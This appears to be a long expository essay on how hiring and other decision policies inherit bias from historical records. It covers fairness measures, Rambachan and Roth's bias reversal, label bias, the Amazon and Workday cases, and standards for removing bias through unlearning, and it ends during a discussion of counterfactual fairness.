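# Removing inherited bias from decision policies trained on historical data: can unlearning do it?

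## How past decisions train new ones

A decision policy is a rule that takes what an organisation knows about a case and returns a decision: hire or reject, lend or refuse, investigate or leave alone. People can write such rules by hand. In machine learning a program works the rule out from examples, and the examples usually come from the organisation's own files, which show what recruiters, loan officers, doctors or older software did with earlier cases. If those past decision-makers treated a group unfairly, the learned policy can carry the unfairness forward. Inherited bias is the name used here for the result: an unjustified disadvantage to a group that a policy acquires from its training data. (People disagree about which disadvantages are unjustified.)

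An employer's historical record might hold each past applicant's CV, the recruiter's decision and, for those who got the job, some note of how they performed. One of these entries serves as the label, which the program learns to predict from the others. The employer can use either the recruiter's decision or later performance as the label, and the two choices lead to different policies.

A protected attribute is a trait, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which the decision should not depend. Removing it from the data is easy, but other inputs carry some of the same information, which is much harder to remove. A postcode can carry information about race, and a gap in employment about illness or childbirth. A proxy is an input that the policy may use and that partly reveals a protected attribute. Many proxies are also useful for legitimate reasons. The name of a college reveals something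 about an applicant's training as well as about who the applicant is, so an employer that removed every input correlated with a protected group would have little left to use.

### A worked example

An invented employer has records on 2,000 past applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Each group has 500 qualified and 500 unqualified applicants, and for simplicity the records correctly show who was qualified. The recruiters hired as follows.

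| | Hired from A | Hired from B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified (500 in each group) | 400 (80%) | 250 (50%) |
| Unqualified (500 in each group) | 100 (20%) | 50 (10%) |
| All (1,000 in each group) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |

The groups are equally qualified, so qualifications cannot explain the gap. The gap would also not be obvious from inside the company, because 80% of the people hired from A were qualified, compared with 83% of those hired from B. A manager who looked only at the staff would find the B employees slightly better and would have no sign that the recruiters had turned away 250 qualified people from B, compared with 100 from A.

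### Three ways to learn from a record

The simplest approach is imitation. The label is the past decision, and the program estimates how often the recruiters hired each kind of applicant. Write μ(q, g) for the recorded hiring rate among applicants with qualification q in group g. A policy that imitates the record hires at that same rate, which gives:

- group A: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%
- group B: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

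The policy has made no mistake by the standard of its training. It has matched the recruiters exactly, and the recruiters favoured A.

Small design choices can make the result much worse or much better, even when the learned estimates are the same. The employer in the example hires at random in proportion to the estimated rate, which matches the recorded rates. Many systems instead use a cutoff to turn the estimate into a yes or a no. If the employer hired everyone with an estimated rate above 50%, it would hire every qualified applicant from A and nobody from B, because qualified B applicants have an estimated rate of exactly 50%. If it lowered the cutoff to 45%, it would hire all the qualified applicants in both groups and no one else.

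A different approach is to predict an outcome and compare the prediction with a threshold. The label is what happened after the decision, such as whether the borrower repaid or the new employee did well. The program estimates the probability p(x) of a good outcome for a person with inputs x, and the organisation says yes when p(x) reaches a threshold t. The threshold depends on how much the organisation gains from a good outcome and loses from a bad one. A lender that earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 9 on each default breaks even where p = 9(1 − p), so it should lend only when p is above 0.9.

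Predicting job performance instead of the recruiters' decisions avoids the recruiters' prejudices only partly, at best. The example employer can observe performance for only the 800 people it hired, and the recruiters chose those 800. Someone also has to judge that performance. If the label is a manager's rating, the program is again learning from a person's decision, made a year later by someone else.

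Offline policy learning addresses the problem more directly by searching for the policy that would have produced the best results if it had been used in the past. "Offline" means that the program works from a fixed record and cannot try out new decisions. Each past case i supplies the inputs xᵢ, the decision aᵢ and a reward rᵢ, a number that measures how good the outcome was. But the record contains the reward only for the decision that somebody made, so no one knows how a rejected applicant would have done.

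A standard remedy is to give more weight to decisions that past decision-makers seldom made. The estimated value of a new policy π is then

V(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where n is the number of cases, π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the chance that the new policy would make the recorded decision, and μ(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the chance that the past decision-makers would. In the example, a qualified person hired from B counts 1/0.5 = 2 times, once for herself and once for a similar applicant whom the recruiters rejected. An unqualified person hired from B counts ten times, and a qualified person hired from A counts 1.25 times. Multiply these weights by the numbers hired and each group comes back to 500 qualified and 500 unqualified people. So the method can correct for the recruiters' uneven choice of whom to try, which imitation cannot do.

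This method works only under three conditions. The recruiters must have hired at least a few people of every kind, because a hiring rate of zero leaves nobody to reweight. The record must include whatever the recruiters acted on. The reward must also be worth pursuing. If managers underrate staff from B, the method will look for the policy whose hires those managers rate most highly.

### Two measures of a gap

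Researchers have proposed many tests for whether a policy treats groups equally, but two are enough to begin with. Let D = 1 stand for a favourable decision, G for the person's group, and Y = 1 for a person who is actually qualified.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The imitating policy fails by 20 percentage points, 50% against 30%.

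Equal opportunity, a criterion set out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires equal rates among the qualified members of each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

On this measure the imitating policy fails by 30 points, 80% against 50%.

A policy can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the employer equalizes the overall hiring rates by hiring 200 more people from B, all of them unqualified. Both rates are now 50%, so demographic parity holds, but a qualified applicant from B still has a 50% chance of being hired, compared with 80% for a qualified applicant from A. Now suppose instead that only 250 people in B were qualified. A policy that hired every qualified applicant and nobody else would satisfy equal opportunity but fail demographic parity, because it would hire 50% of A and 25% of B.

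Equal opportunity seems to suit hiring better because it protects qualified applicants, who have the strongest complaint if they are rejected. But it requires knowing who is qualified, which the example takes as given. In a real company, the best evidence is often a judgement by the same people whose fairness is in doubt. Demographic parity requires only a count of decisions by group, which makes it attractive when nobody trusts the record.

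### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known example of this problem is a hiring tool that Amazon began developing in 2014 but never turned into a finished product. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, was set up to build software that would score job applicants from one to five stars. According to Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on five unnamed people familiar with the work, the team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. It trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs, which covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured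 verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

These terms are proxies, and Amazon first tried to deal with them one at a time by editing the programs to treat them neutrally. According to Dastin's sources, the models might still find other ways of sorting candidates that were just as discriminatory. Executives lost hope, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

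Dastin does not say how large the gap was or which label the models were trained on, so the cause is hard to pin down. A shortage of women among past applicants would lower women's scores if the models scored CVs by their similarity to a mostly male set, but would not by itself do so if the label was "hired or not" and recruiters had hired both sexes at the same rate. Goodman gave the similarity explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, arguing that a tool that looks for CVs resembling its training set is virtually certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce.

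### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells personnel software, including tools that help employers screen applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday pages and got none of them. According to the summary of his complaint in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

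The complaint describes software that does something close to imitation. As quoted in the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), it alleges that the algorithms train only on a company's current employees, and that one tool can "observe that a client-employer disfavors certain candidates" from a protected class and recommend such people less often. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) notes that Workday disputes this account of the training. Workday told the court that the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features, but the judge observed that it had offered no evidence for this.

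In 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but let the case against Workday continue on disparate impact, the legal theory that covers neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. In June 2026, she also allowed a claim that the software screens people out through "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment, to proceed (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday says its technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits. Even if that is true, the allegation could still stand, because a policy can disadvantage a group through proxies without receiving the trait itself.

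In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal mid-case on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In a second July ruling, the court found that Workday does not possess its customers' applicant data, which sits in separate accounts that its contracts bar it from accessing freely. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, adds that Workday's own bias tests of one disputed tool remain protected by legal privilege. The plaintiffs therefore cannot get from Workday two of the most direct kinds of evidence on whether its scores differ by group.

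In September the plaintiffs asked to proceed as a class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people pursuing the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues in its filings that there is no evidence that the software scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

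An employer that finds such a bias in its policy, as the one in the worked example would, might want to remove it without starting over. Machine unlearning, a set of methods for making a trained model behave as if it had never seen chosen records, appears to offer a way. The employer would find the records that carry the discrimination and remove their influence on the policy. Would the resulting policy be free of the bias, and would it stay free in use?

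## What counts as inherited bias

The employer first has to decide what to remove. People use the term "bias" for at least four different problems in training data, and a policy picks up each one differently.

The most familiar source of inherited bias is discriminatory decisions. In the worked example, the recruiters favoured group A and turned away qualified people from group B. The record of their decisions is accurate, but a program that imitates the recruiters treats those decisions as the right answers, so it favours group A too.

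Label bias occurs when the label is a worse measure of what the organisation wants to know for some groups than for others. American judges often see a risk score when they decide whether to detain someone after an arrest. They want to know who will commit another crime, but the score's developers can usually see only who was arrested again or convicted. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, even a program that predicts arrests perfectly will exaggerate that group's offending.

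Selective labels arise when an outcome exists only for people who received a certain decision. A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Every repayment record may be correct, but the records cover only people whom loan officers approved, and the officers may have been stricter with one group than another.

Finally, a record can describe unjust circumstances accurately. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, gives the example of Aliyah, who went to a substandard school because of an unjust distribution of resources and so lacks the skills that many employers want. An employer that tests her skills will measure them correctly. People disagree about whether such a record is biased.

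Real data often has several of these problems at once. A manager's rating of a new employee may be unfair, exists only for people the recruiters hired, and may also correctly reflect the effects of a bad school.

### Why the usual test does not work

Researchers who study unwanted patterns in models often work with images, where the problem is easier. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds so that most waterbirds in the training set appear over water and most landbirds over land. A model can do well in training by relying on the background and ignoring the bird. The link between bird type and background is a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the right answer. Researchers know what kind of bird is in every picture, so they can count the model's mistakes on waterbirds over land and check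 whether a repair has worked.

An employer rarely knows which applicants are truly qualified. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) point out in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that even researchers seldom have access to the true label. Suppose the employer instead tests its policies against the recruiters' own decisions. In the worked example, a policy that hired every qualified applicant from both groups and nobody else would agree with the recruiters in 1,500 of the 2,000 cases. So would a policy that hired every qualified applicant from A and nobody from B. If the recruiters had hired one fewer qualified person from B, the second policy would have scored higher than the first.

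Testing against outcomes can also miss bias. A policy that looks fair for the people who were selected, even after a fairness adjustment, may be unfair to everyone else. And if the record accurately describes unjust circumstances, a test will find no mistake in it.

### Bias in, bias out?

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that the usual summary of the problem, "bias in, bias out", can be backwards when labels are selective. The paper starts from a standard economic model of discrimination, in which a decision-maker judges everyone accurately but holds one group to a different standard. Its main example is police searches, but the argument also applies to hiring.

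In a hypothetical batch of applicants from both groups, all the CVs are equally good. The recruiters also interview the applicants but don't record what they learn in the files. In each group, a third interview well and have a 90% chance of doing the job well, a third interview moderately well and have a 60% chance, and a third interview badly and have a 30% chance. The true average chance is 60% in both groups.

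The recruiters hire anyone from A who has at least a 50% chance of doing well, which includes strong and middling applicants. From B they require 80%, so they hire only strong applicants. The employer then trains a program on the people it hired, to predict performance from the CV and the group. Its hires from A do well 75% of the time and its hires from B 90% of the time. Since all the CVs are the same, the program assigns 75% to every applicant from A and 90% to every applicant from B. If the employer now hires everyone above 80%, it will hire every applicant from B and none from A. The recruiters' prejudice against B has led to a hiring rule that favors B, an effect Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal.

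The algebra is short. Let m(x, g) be the true average chance of success for people with CV x in group g, and let u be the amount by which the interview moves one applicant above or below that average. The recruiters hire when m(x, g) + u reaches t(g), their standard for the group. The program therefore learns

m(x, g) + E[u | u ≥ t(g) − m(x, g)]

where the second term is the average of u among the people who met the standard. That term is a bonus from selection, and raising the standard can only increase it or leave it unchanged. In the example the bonus is 15 points for A and 30 for B.

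Police officers who are biased against Black pedestrians search them on weaker suspicion, so more of those searches find nothing. A program trained on the results then rates Black pedestrians as less likely to carry contraband than it would if the officers had been fair. A weaker form of the same effect explains why the staff hired from B in the original worked example looked slightly better than those hired from A.

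A reversal hardly corrects the bias, since the estimate for B is 30 points too high and so less accurate than the estimate for A. The result also compares more prejudice with less, so B will not necessarily come out ahead. If B had a lower true average for some other reason, the bonus might only narrow the gap.

The choice of label can undo the reversal entirely. Rambachan and Roth prove that the policy inherits the bias if the program predicts the human decision instead of the outcome. It also inherits the bias if someone fills in the missing outcomes with zeros, so that a rejected applicant counts as a failed employee, a practice that they say is common in certain medical applications. With the same invented applicants, the three choices give these estimates:

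| What the program predicts | Training records | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good performance | People hired | 75% | 90% |
| The recruiters' decision | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Hired and performed well | All applicants | 50% | 30% |

Among other conditions, the recruiters must have known something that is missing from the files. If they had judged on CVs alone, u would be zero, and the estimates would be correct for any group from which they hired anyone.

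The form of the prejudice matters too. The result still holds if the recruiters make random errors of judgement, under a technical condition on how the errors are distributed, but Rambachan and Roth warn that stereotyping, or judging one group less accurately than another, may lead to different conclusions. For example, if the recruiters could learn nothing from B's interviews and effectively hired from B at random, 60% of those hires would do well, compared with 75% of hires from A, and the policy would favour A.

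Label bias can also cancel the reversal. If managers poorly rate some good employees from B, so that only 70% of B's hires count as successes, B's success rate falls below A's 75%.

If the program does not receive the group as an input, the result depends on how fully the other inputs act as proxies for it. The reversal still happens if they reveal the group completely, but if they reveal it only partly, more prejudice can move the gap between the groups in either direction.

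Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than four million stops and 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the information the program lacks. They simulated police forces with different levels of prejudice by discarding real searches below a chosen level of predicted risk, which they set separately for Black and white pedestrians. As the simulated prejudice grew, the program placed fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk when it predicted contraband from the remaining searches. It placed more of them there when it predicted the search itself, or a search that found contraband. This is good evidence that the effect survives in messy data, but it isn't evidence about how real officers discriminate, because the simulated officers discriminate in the way the model assumes.

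The old saying probably still holds for many hiring tools. Rambachan and Roth cite several papers noting that developers commonly train such tools on human decisions, and the plaintiffs allege something close to this about Workday. But unlearning is less promising for a tool trained on performance. If the employer could replace its policy with one trained on fair recruiters' hires, B's estimate would fall from 90% to 75%. The employer also couldn't make the program forget the people whom the recruiters wrongly rejected, because they were never in the training set.

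### When an extra input makes decisions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that label bias can make it a mistake to give a program every available input. Developers often do this because they expect the program to use the helpful inputs and ignore the rest.

Two hypothetical people have two past arrests each. One lives where the police detect half of all offences, and the other where they detect a fifth, so the first has committed about four offences and the second about ten. People's offending tends to drift back towards the average. If each person moves halfway towards an average of seven offences, the first then commits 5.5, leading to 2.75 arrests, and the second commits 8.5, leading to 1.7.

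A program that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score. If it also uses the neighbourhood, it correctly predicts more arrests for the first person. The added input makes the score a better predictor of arrests but a worse predictor of crime, so a judge who reads it as a forecast of crime will be harsher on the person who offends less.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive from this the rule that developers should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The proof assumes that the prediction rises or falls in a straight line with the input. If the label differs from the truth only by random, independent error, more information generally helps, as conventional wisdom holds.

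Applying the rule is harder, because it requires a correlation with something nobody has observed. The same researchers used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. The records included real rearrests but not actual offending, so the researchers had to simulate it. The model without the district predicted offending better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, but the model with the district did better when they assumed that these people offended sufficiently more. The researchers could not tell from the records which assumption was true.

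The researchers found a better test in American health care, where some systems use predicted costs to choose patients for extra care. White patients tend to get more treatment than equally sick Black patients, so costs understate Black patients' needs. The researchers trained two models to predict costs, using a synthetic version of real patient data. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs selected more of these patients and more Black patients.

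Removing 22 inputs made the selection both more accurate and more equal, even though the label was as biased as before. This is encouraging for an employer that cannot get a better label, which would be the more direct remedy. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to find the records that cause the bias, because every arrest in a heavily policed district may be justified, and the distortion may come entirely from arrests that police did not make elsewhere.

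### When the record is right and the world was unjust

Now change the worked example so that only 300 of the 1,000 applicants from B are qualified, because the local colleges refused to train people from B. The recruiters have reformed and hold both groups to A's standard, hiring 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified:

- group A: 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 500 = 500 hired, or 50%
- group B: 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 700 = 380 hired, or 38%

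Equal opportunity holds, since a qualified applicant in either group has an 80% chance of being hired, but demographic parity fails because the groups' overall hiring rates differ by 12 points. If the recruiters had kept their old habits towards B, they would have hired only 22% of the group, and the gap would have been 28 points. The recruiters would have accounted for 16 of those points and the colleges for 12, a split that the overall hiring rates alone would not show.

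*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces disputes over whether differences like the 12 points are bias to assumptions that people seldom state. It separates the qualities a decision should depend on from the measurements used in their place. Under one worldview, "what you see is what you get", the measurements reflect the qualities accurately. Under the other, "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in those qualities, whatever the measurements suggest. The data usually cannot show which worldview is correct, because the qualities are typically unmeasurable, as *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) notes.

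On the first worldview, the 12-point gap results from equal treatment. The best reply is that some measurement errors go unnoticed. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, worked differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. The worked example avoids this problem only because its records are correct by assumption.

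On the second worldview, the employer should aim for equal hiring rates. Friedler and colleagues prove that equalizing the decisions avoids discrimination, as they define it, if the groups really are equal. They also give the best objection, that if the groups differ, the better-qualified group gets worse decisions than less skilled people in the other. In the example, to reach 50% for B, the employer would have to hire every qualified applicant and at least 200 of the 700 unqualified ones. That is 29% of B's unqualified applicants, compared with 20% of those in A, and the employer would still reject 100 qualified people from A.

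A defender of "we're all equal" can fall back on a second reading, which Friedler and colleagues also describe. On this reading, the groups do differ, but the decision should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from things outside people's control. Both readings lead to the same mathematics, but evidence affects them differently. An accurate skills test would refute the claim that the groups are equally skilled, but not the claim that people should not be penalized for what the colleges did to them. How convincing this second claim is depends on the decision. A college that selects for potential can reasonably look past poor schooling, but a hospital that needs a surgeon next week has much less room to do so.

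Hellman accepts that the measurement may be right but still objects. She argues that if an action would compound an earlier injustice, that is a moral reason against it. An employer compounds an injustice when it bases a decision on the injustice, or on its immediate effects, and thereby deepens the harm. Rejecting Aliyah for her poor skills does both. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) draws on a 1969 case in which a US federal appeals court prohibited a seniority system that effectively kept African-Americans out of better-paying jobs at their company, an effect a seniority list can have even when it is accurate.

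Hellman does not claim that this reason always outweighs others. Employers have good reasons to want skilled staff, and she allows that the principle may help only applicants who fall just short of their competitors. In the example, the principle might justify preferring B when the applicants are nearly equal, without requiring the employer to close the whole gap.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, replies that an employer who hires on skill is not using the injustice, because skill would be just as useful in a world where nobody had suffered any. His comparison is a state that refuses early release to prisoners who score badly on a personality test for violence, some of them because of childhood abuse. Counting the abuse itself against them would be troubling, but Eidelson thinks using the test is different. He says the state owes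 these prisoners what it owes others who are equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous. Hellman has kept her view and, Eidelson reports, suggests that the two of them may simply have different intuitions. The scope of her principle is also disputed. *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* distinguishes several versions of the duty and argues that, on some of them, algorithm-assisted decisions rarely breach it.

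Eidelson's reply seems right about skills that any employer would want, but, as he recognizes, the gap is still harmful. He objects to its future effects. When advantage follows race or sex, employers come to treat the visible trait as a sign of low skill, people who expect rejection have less reason to train, and the original difference grows. Selection contributes to this cycle even when it is accurate. On this view, the gap would be just as troubling if it had arisen innocently, but closing it is not always an improvement. If a bank relaxed its standards and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, the stricter standards might have done the group less damage.

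Either argument could give the employer a reason to hire more people from B, but neither shows that a particular record is faulty. The colleges committed the wrong. The employer's files contain 2,000 accurate descriptions of applicants and 2,000 decisions made by the same standard, so there are no obvious records to unlearn.

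## What removing it would mean

An employer that has decided which disadvantages count as bias still needs a test for whether the bias is gone. There are at least five possible tests, and a policy can pass some while failing others.

### Five standards

Call the historical record R, the training procedure T, and the records whose influence the employer wants to remove the forget set, F. Under the retraining standard, the changed policy should match T(R without F), the policy that the same procedure would produce from the remaining records. Training usually involves some chance, such as the order in which the program reads the records, so strictly speaking, unlearning and retraining should produce each possible policy with the same probability. The standard does not require the retrained policy to be fair.

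The erasure standard concerns the inside of the model. On the way to a decision, a model turns a person's inputs into intermediate numbers, Z. The policy passes if those numbers are statistically independent of the group:

P(Z = z | G = A) = P(Z = z | G = B) for every z

Someone who saw only Z could then guess the person's group no better than someone who had seen nothing.

A policy meets the parity standard if its decisions produce equal rates across groups, regardless of how it makes them. The employer picks the measure, such as demographic parity or equal opportunity. A policy that meets the erasure standard also satisfies demographic parity, because decisions that depend only on Z cannot differ by group on average if Z does not differ by group. But a policy can satisfy demographic parity without meeting the erasure standard. For example, an employer can equalize hiring rates by using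 a separate cutoff for each group, which requires giving the policy each applicant's group.

The fair-history standard requires the policy to decide as it would if it had been trained on a fair history. If R* is the record a fair past would have produced, the policy should match T(R*). Because that past never happened, someone has to describe it. *What Is Fairness?* (2022) proposes a version of the standard based on a "fictitious" world in which the protected attribute has no effect. The developer estimates what each person's inputs would have been in that world.

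Finally, the long-run standard requires that using the policy leave the groups no further apart. Let W(g, t) be the average in group g at time t of something that matters, such as income or skill. The policy passes if, at every later time t,

|W(A, t) − W(B, t)| ≤ |W(A, 0) − W(B, 0)|

*Pragmatic Fairness* (Gultchin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) designs policies from historical data with related aims. One constraint reduces the gap in outcomes as far as the available actions allow. Another shares the gains from a new policy equally, which keeps the old gap in place. Either could meet the long-run standard, but only the first would satisfy someone who wants the gap closed.

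### The standards applied to the worked example

If the employer in the original example removes group membership from the inputs and no proxy for it is available, the policy's only input is whether an applicant is qualified. The recruiters hired 650 of the 1,000 qualified applicants and 150 of the 1,000 unqualified ones. A policy that imitates them therefore hires 65% of qualified applicants and 15% of unqualified ones, which works out to 40% of each group.

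This policy passes the erasure standard because qualifications are equally common in both groups and so don't indicate which group someone belongs to. It also satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity, but it fails the fair-history standard. If the recruiters had held B to A's standard, they would have hired 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified, or 50% of each group. The blind policy spreads the effect of the recruiters' prejudice evenly across both groups, so 75 qualified people in each miss out.

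There can also be more than one fair history. If the recruiters had held A to B's standard, they would have hired 30% of each group. Hiring 50% of each group would have required the employer to fill 1,000 jobs instead of 800. With only 800 jobs, fair recruiters would have hired 40% of each group. The retraining standard can lead to yet another result, because once the 250 rejections of qualified people from B are removed, every qualified applicant from B left in the record was hired.

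In the variant where the colleges refused to train people from B, and only 300 of its 1,000 applicants are qualified, the answer depends on which biases the employer corrects. If it corrects only the recruiters' bias, the policy hires 38% of B. If it also corrects the colleges' bias, the policy should hire 50%.

Changing the training data is not enough to reach 50%. A policy trained on the repaired record would learn to hire 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people, and applied to the real applicants, it would still hire 38% of B. The employer would also have to treat the applicants as they would have been if the colleges had been fair, which is why *What Is Fairness?* recommends both training and predicting in the fictitious world. Here 200 of the 700 unqualified applicants would have been qualified, but nobody knows which. If the employer spreads this adjustment evenly across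 the 700, it hires about 37% of them, compared with 20% of unqualified people from A.

| Policy | Hires from A | Hires from B | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *500 qualified in B* | | | | |
| Imitates the recruiters | 50% | 30% | No | No |
| Blind to group | 40% | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Fair history, by A's standard | 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| *300 qualified in B* | | | | |
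| Recruiters corrected | 50% | 38% | No | Yes |
| Recruiters and colleges corrected | 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes |

The erasure standard is especially demanding in the variant. Of the 800 qualified applicants, 500 come from A, so qualification itself carries information about the group, and a policy that made full use of qualification would fail the standard.

### Why parity measures conflict

A group's base rate is the share of its members who are qualified. When base rates differ between groups, an employer generally cannot satisfy all the common parity measures at once.

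The reformed recruiters in the variant hire 400 qualified and 100 unqualified people from A, so 80% of those hires are qualified. From B, they hire 240 qualified and 140 unqualified people, so 63% are qualified. The recruiters have treated equally qualified people equally, but a manager who learns that a new employee comes from B has some reason to think that person is less likely to be qualified. The policy therefore fails predictive parity, which requires the same share of selected people to be qualified in each group.

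Write p for a group's base rate, h₁ for the rate at which the policy hires its qualified members and h₀ for the rate at which it hires the rest. The share of hires who are qualified is

p h₁ / (p h₁ + (1 − p) h₀)

If h₁ and h₀ are the same in both groups, this share is higher in the group with the higher base rate, unless the policy never hires an unqualified person or never hires a qualified one. Demographic parity has a similar problem. The overall hiring rate is p h₁ + (1 − p) h₀, so it can be the same in groups with different base rates only if the policy hires qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

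*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) reports that several researchers reached versions of this result independently. The paper's own response is that if group membership affects who becomes qualified, the employer should look for a predictor of good work that group membership did not affect, rather than base its decisions on qualification as it stands.

### Counterfactual fairness

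A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that the group affects changed to match. Let X be the person's other inputs and U the background factors that the group does not influence. For every group g and set of inputs x, every other group g′ and every decision d, the policy must satisfy

P(D_{G←g}(U) = d | X = x, G = g) = P(D_{G←g′}(U) = d | X = x, G = g)

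where the subscript G←g′ means "with the group set to g′". To work out the right-hand side, an analyst first uses the person's actual inputs to estimate U, then changes the group in a causal model, and then runs the model forward to see what the inputs and the decision would have been.

Removing a protected attribute from a policy's inputs can make the policy less fair, as in Kusner and colleagues' example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to buy red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge that group. If it uses both race and colour, it can correct for the group's general liking for red, and in a simple linear model its predictions then depend only on aggressiveness.

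The test for counterfactual fairness changes a person's group but keeps the world as it is, whereas the fair-history standard supposes that history had been fair and keeps the person's group the same. If group has no effect on qualification in the original example, the blind policy is counterfactually fair even though it hires fewer people than fair recruiters would have.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness adds little, because an algorithm that satisfies one criterion satisfies the other or needs only a trivial change to do so. Silva (2024), who helped develop counterfactual fairness, defended it in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest causal models, but not that it always does,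 and he rejects the claim that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Suppose an employer ranks applicants within their own group, A or B, and hires the top 40% of each. This satisfies demographic parity, but it is counterfactually fair only if the people in the top 40% of B would also have been in the top 40% of A had they belonged to it. No data can settle this, because each person is observed in only one group.

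Silva seems to be right about the logic, but his reply implies that anyone who claims a policy is counterfactually fair is relying on assumptions that even an experiment could not fully check.

### Can race or sex vary alone?

A more basic objection is that the question makes no sense. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, point out that causal models assume modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could be changed without changing the others. They compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Sunday Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so it would be odd to call it an effect of being Catholic. If all Catholics went to a temple on Saturdays instead, a modular model would treat the category "Catholic" as unchanged, even though it would have become something else.

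Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal model has an arrow from sex to choice of department. They reply that the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in society, and so is not the effect of a separate trait. Kohler-Hausmann had made a similar case about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, stressing that her objection is not about the practical difficulty of changing anyone's race.

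Counterfactual fairness avoids part of this objection because its formula holds fixed only what the protected attribute does not affect. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) accordingly classes it with methods that change "what needs to be changed" along with the attribute, although *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) describes it as assuming that the person's other features stay the same. A model can let a person's schooling and postcode change with race, but it still has to treat them as effects of race rather than parts of it.

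Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, observes that many good experiments never try to change race itself. In a famous study, researchers changed a signal of race by sending employers CVs with stereotypically Black or white names, and the white names received 50% more callbacks. An employer can do the same with software by editing the name on a CV and running the policy again. This is a good test for discrimination by signal, but it doesn't help decide what to do about skills that unfair colleges failed to teach.

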